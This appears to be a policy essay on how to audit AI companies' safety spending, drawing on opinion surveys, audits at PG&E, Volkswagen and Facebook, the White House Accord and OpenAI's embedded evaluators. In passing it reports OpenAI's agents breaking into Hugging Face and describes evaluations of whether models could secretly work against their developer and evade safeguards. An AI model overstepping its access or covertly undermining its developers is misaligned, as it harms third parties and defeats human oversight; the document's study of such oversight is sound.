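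People's views on regulating AI seem to depend more on party than on familiarity with it. In a June and July survey of 1,320 Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 71% of people who didn't use AI thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 63% of heavy users. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points. The survey doesn't show whether heavy users prefer engineers to accountants as auditors, though they might, because they know more about the technology.

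### Why the support may be softer than it looks

Survey respondents can agree that independent experts should test AI without giving anything up. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but 69% of the same respondents also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and they didn't have to choose between testing and staying ahead. The price of a spending audit may not be much of an obstacle. The $2 million audit in the earlier example would cost 20 cents for each of 10 million subscribers, which most people would probably accept, though getting them to read the report would be harder.

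Answers also depend on how the question is worded. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. About a week later, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". That option applies only to powerful systems, and its condition makes stopping sound temporary and reasonable. Estimates of how many Americans trust their own government to regulate AI vary too. Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds* gives Pew's figure as 44%, while dev.ua, a technology news site, cites 31% from Stanford University's AI Index.

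Those polls differed in more than their wording, so a randomised comparison is better evidence. Verasight asked about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. His name reduced support from 69% to 64%. With about 845 people in each half, that difference is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly produce, but the drop was larger among Republicans, from 59% to 48%.

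Naming the checker could have a similar effect. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, found that Kamala Harris voters were more supportive of safety tests when the question didn't present them as a White House policy. The 89% who support "independent, third-party review" were not told the reviewer's name, political history or clients. Some of them would presumably change their minds if they learned that the company had chosen and paid the reviewer.

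Few respondents are likely to have seen an AI audit report. In the KPMG study, 83% of people weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country. When respondents say they want independent experts, they are expressing a sensible general principle rather than judging how such experts work or what a clean opinion from them would be worth.

### A more useful question

A better survey would show everyone the same spending claim but randomly vary who checked it and who paid for the check. One version could read: "An AI company reported that it spent 7.7% of its research budget on safety last year. A large accounting firm examined its records and agreed with the figure. The company paid for the work." In other versions, the checker could be university engineers, a non-profit, a government agency or a rival AI company, and the money could come from a government levy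 or a charitable foundation. Everyone would then estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the figure is accurate.

Asking people directly whether the funder matters to them wouldn't be enough, because their general beliefs about funders may not affect how they judge a particular report, as with the Dutch psychiatrists.

Pairing each of five checkers with each of three funders makes 15 versions of the claim. If 300 people read each version and another 300 read the claim with no check, the survey would need 4,800 respondents, and each checker would have 900 ratings. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 25 points, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than two or three points between two checkers. Within a party that made up a third of the sample, chance gaps would rarely exceed about four points, which is small enough to reveal a checker that one party believes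 and the other doesn't.

The survey should also let people answer "don't know", since more than half of Verasight's respondents wanted that option when judging a real dispute. And it should ask how likely the company's models are to be safe, to see whether naming some checkers widens the expectation gap more than naming others.

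## Case histories: audits of promised spending in other industries

Survey respondents can only imagine how an audit of safety spending would turn out. In a few cases outside AI, a company promised to spend money on safety or repair, or claimed it had, and someone checked the spending or could have. The most useful case involves a California gas company, because experts later argued over the audit before a judge.

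### What Pacific Gas and Electric spent on its pipelines

On 9 September 2010 a pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. California's utility regulator sets the prices PG&E charges, partly by forecasting what the company will need to spend on things such as pipelines. A company that spends less than the forecast can usually keep the difference, at least until the regulator next sets prices, so customers might have paid for safety work that PG&E never did.

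The regulator's safety division hired Overland Consulting, a firm that specialises in utilities, to compare the forecasts with PG&E's actual spending from 1997 to 2010. PG&E didn't choose the auditor, but the safety division wasn't neutral, since it used the audit as evidence in a case against the company.

Overland reported in December 2011 that PG&E had spent $39.2 million less than forecast on operating and maintaining its gas transmission system, and $95.4 million less on capital, such as new pipes. Between 1999 and 2010 the business had also collected $429.8 million more than it needed to earn its authorised profit.

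In its first public response, a statement of 12 January, PG&E (2012) said that it took the findings very seriously and that its past gas operations "were not what they should have been". It didn't dispute Overland's figures. In June, however, PG&E submitted testimony from an expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, who calculated that the company had spent more than forecast.

Overland's project manager replied to him in August. The table shows both sides' totals, as given in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012).

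| | Overland, after corrections | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, compared with forecast | $40 million under | $19 million over |
| Capital, compared with forecast | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Revenue above what the authorised profit required | $435 million | $479.5 million |
| Average yearly return on shareholders' money | 14.3% | 14.6% |

Both experts thought the gas business had been very profitable, and they agreed almost exactly on how much capital PG&E had spent, at $1.616 billion and $1.617 billion. They disagreed about the forecast, which Overland put at $1.733 billion and O'Loughlin at $1.355 billion.

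The forecast was hard to establish because, in every year except 2004, the regulator had approved a negotiated settlement on prices without deciding how much of the money was for pipelines. The experts had to work backwards from the settlements. For 2004, when the regulator had ruled on the forecast itself, the two experts largely agreed that PG&E had underspent by about $70 million, according to the safety division.

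OpenAI's 20% pledge resembles the settlement years. An auditor and the company could agree exactly on how much compute safety teams used and still disagree by a factor of forty on how much the company had promised.

O'Loughlin's figure for operations and maintenance also included $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion. Without that money, the $19 million overspend he found becomes a $3 million underspend. Harpster argued for leaving it out because the costs resulted from PG&E's own violations of safety rules. The criteria for an AI company's safety spending would need a similar exclusion. Otherwise a developer whose agents broke into another company could count the cleanup as safety spending, and a worse accident would raise its safety share.

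Overland had made mistakes too, including a data entry error and the wrong cut-off year in a tax calculation. It also accepted four of O'Loughlin's changes to its capital forecast, which raised the estimated shortfall from $95.4 million to $116.7 million. An opponent who could see Overland's calculations improved them, even though the result hurt his own client. To do the same, an AI company's critics would need the full report rather than a one-page summary, and as much of the underlying calculation as confidentiality allows.

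### What convinced the judge

The judge in the San Bruno case rejected both experts' methods (Wetzell, 2014, *Presiding Officer's Decision*). He declined to find that PG&E had spent more or less than forecast in any of the settlement years. Even with a firm forecast, he would have had trouble deciding whether the company had underspent on safety, because its accounting system didn't separate safety costs from other costs.

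He turned instead to whether PG&E had spent less than it needed to keep its pipelines safe. O'Loughlin had acknowledged that this was a separate question from how much customers had paid for. The later chapters of Overland's report addressed this question using PG&E's internal budget reviews and emails, and PG&E offered no testimony to rebut those chapters.

These documents recorded how much funding the gas business had requested and how much it received. In 2008 it spent 30% less than it had requested on integrity management, the work of finding and assessing threats to pipelines. In 2009 managers set that budget 32% below the request. PG&E had inspected an average of 125 miles of pipeline a year with devices that travel inside the pipe, but the average fell to 26 miles in 2009 and 2010. According to an internal review, engineers would "strongly prefer" to use these devices on higher-stress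 pipelines, but current funding didn't allow it.

PG&E often inspected pipes with a cheaper method that can detect external corrosion but not seam flaws. The San Bruno pipe broke at a badly welded seam. Even a bigger budget might not have prevented the explosion, because PG&E's records wrongly listed that pipe as seamless.

Wetzell concluded that PG&E had made unsafe budget cuts from January 2008 until the explosion. The safety division had alleged that the cuts began in 1998, but most of its evidence came from the last three years.

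An auditor could look for similar documents at an AI company. At OpenAI, for example, the Superalignment team's requests for compute and the executives' answers would be useful evidence even if nobody could agree on what 20% meant. Refusals alone wouldn't prove that a company had neglected safety, since teams often ask for more than they need. PG&E's documents were more damaging because they also predicted the consequences. A 2007 review warned that the system's long-term reliable operation was "jeopardized at the current level of funding".

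In April 2015 the regulator's commissioners voted for $1.6 billion in penalties, and PG&E said it didn't expect to appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015). The commission's president, Picker (2015), had proposed $850 million of gas safety improvements at shareholders' expense, a $400 million refund to customers, a $300 million fine and about $50 million for other remedies. The penalties covered 2,425 violations from three investigations, including one into PG&E's record-keeping, so they don't show what the budget cuts alone would have cost the company.

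The experts never settled their dispute over the forecast. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, the consulting firm Brattle's summary of its work for the case, still says that PG&E spent at least the authorised amounts and that the regulator's audit was deficient. A member of the public comparing the two sides' summaries would find qualified experts giving opposite answers.

Overland also audited PG&E's spending on the smaller distribution lines that carry gas to customers. Claims Journal (2013) reported that Overland couldn't say exactly how the company had spent the money, but blamed ineffective management. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than it received from customers.

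### The yearly reports since San Bruno

After the explosion, the California Public Utilities Commission began to track PG&E's safety spending as it happened. An early commission report (2012) was meant to show whether PG&E was spending its allocated funds on pipeline and gas storage safety. The commission ordered its safety staff to immediately report any problems they detected.

California's large utilities now file a Risk Spending Accountability Report every year, comparing authorised with actual spending on safety, reliability and maintenance. The regulator's staff review the report and ask for more information. Their review is less independent than Overland's audit, because they start with the company's figures, but it happens every year and doesn't need an explosion to prompt it.

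According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), PG&E spent $15.8 billion in 2024, 15.4% more than authorised. Most of the excess went to its electricity network. Operating and maintenance spending on gas transmission and storage, the business involved in San Bruno, was $159 million (27%) below the authorised amount. PG&E could have had good reasons for this, but a reader who saw only the total wouldn't have known to ask for them. An AI company could similarly spend more on safety overall while cutting its research on how to control future models.

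The reports also compare planned and completed work where PG&E can count it, which matters because a company can spend more and accomplish less. In one programme to replace worn electrical equipment, PG&E spent $252.2 million, 74% more than the authorised $144.9 million. But each unit of work cost $14,149, 91% more than the $7,415 used to set the budget. If those averages covered the whole programme, PG&E did about 9% less work than planned.

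A report on AI safety spending could include similar counts, such as the number of models tested or the chip-hours used for interpretability research. Some work doesn't divide into comparable units, which is why PG&E gave no counts for areas such as information technology. A count of research papers could be worse than no count, because a company could raise it by publishing shorter papers.

PG&E has to explain differences above set thresholds. For operating expenses, the threshold is $10 million, or $5 million if the difference is more than 20%. For the amount of work, it is 20%. Without these thresholds, readers would face hundreds of explanations of small differences. But PG&E interpreted some of the rules too narrowly. It reported whether it had completed its work only for programmes that had underspent by more than a threshold. The staff told it to report on all of them. The staff also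 found errors in several tables, which PG&E corrected.

The regulator's consumer advocates complained that PG&E had failed for five years in a row to finish an approved programme to replace deteriorating power lines. PG&E underspent on that programme by $101 million from 2020 to 2024, and in 2024 alone it overspent by about $220 million on a programme that includes emergency replacement of failed lines. The advocates argued that the underspending and overspending were linked, and asked for a corrective plan with deadlines. The staff described the complaint in their review, but recommended only ways to make future reports more accurate, complete and easier to use.

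The reports may be more useful to the advocates than to the staff who review them, because the advocates can use the figures to argue for change. An AI company's annual report would similarly need a reader with the time and expertise to notice that the same work had gone unfinished for five years.

### Volkswagen's two billion dollars

Volkswagen's case shows how promised spending can be defined in advance. After the company admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars, a US court approved a settlement that required it to invest $2 billion in zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs) over ten years. Its subsidiary Electrify America planned the spending. The *California ZEV Investment Plan* (2017) covers the state's $800 million share, and the *National ZEV Investment Plan* (2017) covers the $1.2 billion for the rest of the country.

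Because Volkswagen promised a fixed sum rather than a percentage, there was no base figure to argue about. The settlement also defined "creditable costs", which counted towards the $2 billion. Each cost had to be for planning, installing, operating or maintaining an investment in an approved plan. Volkswagen had to incur it after the parties filed the settlement with the court, and had to follow written guidance on accounting and documentation.

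Suppose Volkswagen claimed $10 million of spending: $6 million for chargers in an approved plan, $3 million for chargers it had finished before the settlement, and $1 million for a project that wasn't in any plan. Only the $6 million could count. The rule against counting earlier work would have been useful in OpenAI's pledge, which didn't specify whether existing safety work could count towards the 20%.

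The California Air Resources Board (2017), the state's air pollution regulator, gave Volkswagen guidance on its first 30-month spending plan, so it could influence the spending before it happened. An auditor could then compare each cost with the approved plan, the invoice and the charger itself. Chargers are easier to check than computing jobs because anyone can visit one and see whether it works.

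Volkswagen also sells electric cars, so it could profit from some of this investment. The settlement partly addressed this by requiring public awareness campaigns to be brand-neutral, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Volkswagen Information & Document Archive*. Volkswagen therefore couldn't count advertisements for its own cars. An AI company might adopt a similar rule for some joint costs, for example by counting a safety tool only if it also gives the tool to competitors. That would exclude some valuable work, such as safeguards that fit only the company's own models.

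The public could comment on the settlement before the court approved it, and the US government made some minor changes afterwards. But at a US House of Representatives hearing soon after the approval, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Settlement*, the chairman said his subcommittee had significant questions about the $2 billion programme.

The settlement shows that a company and its regulators can write detailed criteria for promised spending. It is weaker evidence that such criteria prevent exaggeration, which depends on how carefully someone tests the costs. The rule on dates also couldn't exclude chargers that Volkswagen would have built later anyway. A target in dollars gives a company little reason to find cheaper chargers, since it gets the same credit for spending $1 million on five as on ten.

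### Facebook's thirteen billion dollars

In September 2021 Facebook published an unaudited claim much like those AI companies have made. In *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), the company said it had invested more than $13 billion in "teams and technology" for safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working in this area. In an accompanying fact sheet, Facebook (2021) said it had 10,000 people working in this area in 2016.

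Both figures came from Facebook's own count. The company didn't say which projects it included or how it counted people who worked on safety only part of the time. The second omission was probably significant, because Facebook also said it had embedded safety and security teams in its product development teams.

Wagner (2021), in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, reported that Facebook had spent the money since the US election in November 2016, a period of almost five years. If the number of people working on safety and security rose steadily from 10,000 to 40,000 over that time, they did about 120,000 person-years of work. An auditor might have asked about the resulting rough average of $108,000 per person per year, which assumes that none of the $13 billion went to technology.

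That is low for Californian software engineers, but reasonable if many of the 40,000 were lower-paid content moderators. Facebook could also have counted each part-time safety worker as one person but included only part of their pay. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

Nobody outside Facebook had set an amount it was supposed to spend, either. The total could therefore impress readers without showing whether Facebook had spent enough, or even whether its spending had grown faster than the company.

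### What PwC examined at Facebook

A 2012 order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had already required Facebook to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments.

PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2017) covers the two years to 11 February 2017. It concludes that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained the data of millions of its users, a number later estimated at 87 million.

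The wording of PwC's opinion helps explain how this could happen. PwC addressed its report to Facebook's management and examined what it called "Management's Assertion", in which the company described its privacy programme and claimed to have implemented it. PwC tested that claim against "Company-specific criteria". The full opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, was based on the programme as management had described it.

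Suppose a company's privacy programme requires staff to review every outside app before it can collect users' data. An auditor could sample 50 apps, find a completed review for each, and conclude that the control works. The developer of one of those apps could then sell the data to a consultancy, and the auditor's opinion would still be correct, because the programme never required anyone to check what developers did with the data.

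PwC's methods may also have been unlikely to uncover a problem that managers didn't mention. Its previous assessment, *Report of Independent Accountants* (2015), lists inquiry, observation and inspection as its procedures. An auditor can interview staff, watch them work and read their documents without tracing where the data went.

The published evidence doesn't establish whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality depends on the auditor finding a breach and reporting it. Under narrow criteria, however, an auditor could find a serious problem and conclude that it didn't affect the opinion. An AI company could set similarly narrow criteria by having management assert only that the company followed its own safety spending policy. This would encourage the kind of form-checking that Power criticised.

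In June 2015, FTC staff asked about the scope of PwC's previous assessment, particularly how it had treated companies that Facebook had bought. The question was sensible, but the answer wouldn't have revealed what outside app developers were doing.

The public had even less opportunity. PwC marked its reports highly confidential, and the 2017 assessment attracted attention only after newspapers exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair in March 2018. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC for the assessments that month and obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 one in April (EPIC, 2018). In *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks*, Ortutay (2018) described the copy on the FTC's website as heavily redacted.

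In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a new order. The order requires the assessor to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying primarily on management's assertions, and it lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor. These changes address two weaknesses of the earlier assessments, but the assessor could still examine the wrong practices.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who chose the checker | Baseline | What the checker could see | What the public could see | What followed |
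|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E, audit of 1997–2010 | The regulator's safety division | Disputed, except for 2004 | Accounts, budget reviews and internal emails | Testimony and a detailed ruling | A finding of unsafe budget cuts, in a case that ended in penalties |
| PG&E, report on 2024 | The regulator's own staff did the review | Authorised spending, partly inferred from decisions on prices | PG&E's report and its answers to questions | The figures, the staff's review and the advocates' complaint | Recommendations for future reports |
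| Volkswagen | Regulators outside the company reviewed its plans | $2 billion, with written rules on costs | Proposed investments and cost documentation | The plans, guidance and settlement | A commitment a court could enforce |
| Facebook, $13 billion claim | Nobody | None | Nothing | One spending total and two headcounts | No independent check of the claim |
| Facebook, privacy assessment | Facebook, under the FTC's order | The company's own criteria | Controls that management had described | A redacted copy, after the scandal | A stricter order in 2019 |

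The auditor chosen by the regulator was more critical than the one working for the company, which fits the Gujarat results. But Overland investigated after a fatal explosion, using internal documents and knowing what had gone wrong, while PwC did a routine assessment. The two cases can't show how much of the difference came from who chose the auditor.

The evidence about baselines is a little stronger, because PG&E's experts disagreed about most years but largely agreed about the one in which the regulator had set a clear forecast. But that is only one year, and their agreement didn't show how much of the missing $70 million was for safety. An AI company could avoid both problems by publishing its safety budget in advance and recording safety costs separately.

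These cases provide some evidence about whether audits find the truth, but very little about whether the public believes them. Overland's evidence of budget cuts convinced a judge who had still rejected its main calculation. But judges and utility experts read hundreds of pages of testimony, and most customers don't. A customer might have believed Overland simply because the pipeline had exploded.

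PwC's opinion couldn't have reassured many Facebook users when PwC wrote it, because they couldn't read it. By the time they could, the scandal had given them a reason to doubt it. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK* was one of the articles that reported the contrast between the opinion and the scandal. The case doesn't show how people would have reacted if they had read the opinion before the scandal, when a famous accounting firm's name might have persuaded them.

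There are only a few of these cases, and they are well known partly because something went badly wrong. An audit rarely makes the news when it confirms that a gas company replaced all the pipes it promised to, or when it misses a shortfall that never causes an explosion. The cases therefore can't show how often audits of promised spending succeed.

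## Outside reviews of AI developers so far

AI companies have opened some of their work to outside reviewers since the summer of 2026, and six have promised to hire auditors. Nobody seems to have asked these reviewers to examine safety spending. Some of the reviewers work inside the companies, though, close to the records a spending auditor would need.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The signers believe that each company training and deploying frontier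 models, meaning the most capable ones, should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
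4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

An auditor can test a company's controls without looking at its budget. Suppose the company requires someone to review every alert from its monitoring system within an hour. The auditor samples 200 alerts and finds that reviewers met the deadline for 190 of them. Readers of the audit would learn that the control mostly works, but not how many reviewers the company employs.

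Spending would come up only if too little of it caused a control to fail. If the system produced 1,000 alerts a day and the reviewers could handle only 300, the auditor would find a backlog and might trace it to a lack of staff. But research on how to control future models isn't one of the controls the auditor tests, so a company could halve that research and still pass.

The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and doesn't require the results to be published, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. In the earlier example of careful and careless companies, even a strict auditor didn't deter the careless company if that company could keep a bad report private.

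Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but there is no legal penalty for ignoring it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of national security agreements objects that the signers only "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, and use "will" only for their promise to meet regularly. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, because the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. FTC enforcement would probably work better for a spending figure than for the Accord, because the FTC could compare a claim of 7.7% with the company's records but would have a hard time proving that a company's controls weren't "robust".

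After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signers would form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

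A company may hire its auditor a month before it finishes writing the standards the auditor will test against. If the auditor helps write them, it will later be checking its own work. A spending audit would have the same problem if the company hired the auditor before settling the joint-cost rule.

### What the audit firms object to

In November two people from the audit industry asked for stricter rules. One of them, Desai (2026), wrote in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour, because the Accord doesn't establish who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of the work. The article discloses that she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance.

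The other piece, Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calls for rules for "people like me". It defends a credible audit market partly because such a market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The Gujarat plants offer some support for this, since on average they paid well below the cost of a proper audit.

Both have something to gain, because rules that require accreditation would favour firms that already have it. Such rules could also shut out small technical groups that understand AI models better. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have useful skills, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. In a spending audit, an accountant could check the total against the ledger while an engineer decides whether a job called "robustness test"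 was safety research.

Desai also describes a new joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A similar partnership could audit safety spending, though this one tests how agents behave and wouldn't show customers what share of the developer's compute went to safety.

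### State laws

The Accord leaves room for its steps to become law, and some states have already started. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits could reveal about spending depends on what the auditor must test. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety plan will examine the budget only if the plan contains one, and a company has little reason to include a figure it might miss.

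New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. A company can describe its tests and safeguards in detail in its protocol without saying how many people or chips it devotes to them.

As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Enrolment would let readers look up an unfamiliar auditor. But a registered auditor could still accept a company's generous definition of safety, so a state that wanted comparable spending figures would also have to write the criteria.

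### AI Assurance Levels

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is much more detailed than the Accord. It has 48 authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it. Some work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These authors know the practical difficulties, but their employers could also benefit if audits become common.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence a reader can have in the findings. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information and more of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The two higher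 levels aren't feasible yet.

If a company claimed that 12% of its compute went to safety, an AAL-1 auditor might see only a summary prepared by the company. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the summary with the scheduler's logs and interview the researchers. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had forged the logs or hidden a whole cluster.

Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the things auditors should be able to see, along with training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Theirs is the only one of these proposals and reviews that names the records a spending audit would need. But the auditors would use those records to verify safety claims and evaluate safety practices. If a company published the share it spends on safety, an auditor could check that figure. If the company made no claim about spending, the auditor would have no reason to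 publish a figure, even after seeing how the company divided its compute.

The proposal also covers risks including misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor who used that list to define safety spending would count all of a company's security work, a choice that noticeably raised the safety share in the earlier example budget.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Companies can reallocate chips within days, so a statement about current spending could be wrong that quickly. A figure for last year's spending won't go out of date in this way.

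### Rules for independence

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring them to disclose financial relationships and standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between the AI industry and audit firms, in either direction. Without these periods, an auditor might go easy on a company that could hire her next year, or review decisions she made as its employee last year.

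Shares are an especially awkward financial tie. People who understand AI developers' computing clusters may have worked for a developer and received shares as part of their pay. Suppose an expert on the audit team owns $1 million of the company's shares, and a damaging report would lower their price by 5%. She would lose $50,000, which might be more than her fee. Disclosing the shares would leave that money at stake, and the disclosure could backfire as it did in the coin-jar game. Making her sell the shares or barring her from that audit would be safer, but either rule would shrink a small pool of experts.

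On payment, Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to the company-pays model need urgent exploration. The evidence from Gujarat gives them some support.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the US audit inspector, the PCAOB. It could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund separate public assessments of audit quality.

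### Choosing, accrediting or assigning auditors

Cato argues that companies should stay free to choose auditors the government hasn't licensed, because licensing has its own pitfalls. It also expects audits to assure the public that companies are meeting the highest standards of care. That is too much to expect of an auditor who tests only the controls a company has chosen.

Suppose five firms can audit a developer, and one of them is lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can hire the lenient firm every year. Accreditation prevents this only if the accrediting body notices the leniency and removes the firm. If a public body assigns auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, the developer gets the lenient firm about one year in five. Combining accreditation with random assignment would be better still, since random assignment limits the damage from any bad firm the accrediting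 body has missed.

A government that assigns auditors could abuse that power, for instance by excluding firms it dislikes. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to reviewing advanced models. Many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Drawing auditors at random from a published list would give officials less influence than letting them choose each one, although they could still interfere with the list.

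Some Republicans might not believe a technical nonprofit they associate with effective altruism, however good its engineers are. A large accounting firm might seem more neutral to them but know less about AI.

### What outsiders have been able to review

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its summer 2026 safety index itself and didn't need their permission. But the index relied mostly on public information and a survey that only five of the nine answered. Public information on spending consists of company claims like OpenAI's 20% pledge, and survey answers are self-reported too. An index can usefully show that a company has disclosed nothing about its safety budget, but it can't establish how large that budget is.

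Reviewers who work with a company see more, but they may have to let it check what they write. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it access to the model, the raw text of the model's reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In a note on its independence, METR (2026) said that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the evaluation. Readers can't tell whether the team asked for any changes. METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, and a spending auditor under similar terms should do the same.

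After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. Mother Jones isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but much of its criticism quotes the reviewers themselves.

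The investigators had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Three people working on site for six days provide at most 18 person-days. A spending auditor would need much longer to examine 80 projects and interview the people who ran them. Ordinary software can easily add up chip-hours, but classifying hundreds of projects takes judgement, so an auditor who used AI agents to classify them should have people recheck a random sample.

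According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. The stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. The firings may have been justified, but thezvi thinks they could deter other employees from talking to outside reviewers. A spending auditor would need employees' help to find out which compute requests the company had refused.

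### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Reported terms |
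|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | OpenAI and METR still have to agree on a second, broader assessment of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
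| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's inner workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo's team alone will have about 500 working days inside OpenAI, while the Hugging Face investigation had 18 or fewer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is a large improvement, but none of the four firms will examine budgets, and thezvi points out that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which would include the 20% pledge.

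Altman's promise of "employee-like access" went further than these terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't pre-approved.

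Some of these limits would seriously weaken a spending audit. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without being on OpenAI's approved list. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose a researcher told an auditor that managers had refused eight of her ten requests for chips. Under these rules, the auditor would have to find the requests in the company's records or ask the company to confirm them. If the company refused, the auditor could report the refusal, which would at least warn readers that something was missing.

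Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A spending audit would have to avoid that restriction. If 40% of a company's safety compute went to testing unreleased models, leaving out that compute would make the published safety share far too low. An auditor could include it in the total without naming or describing the models.

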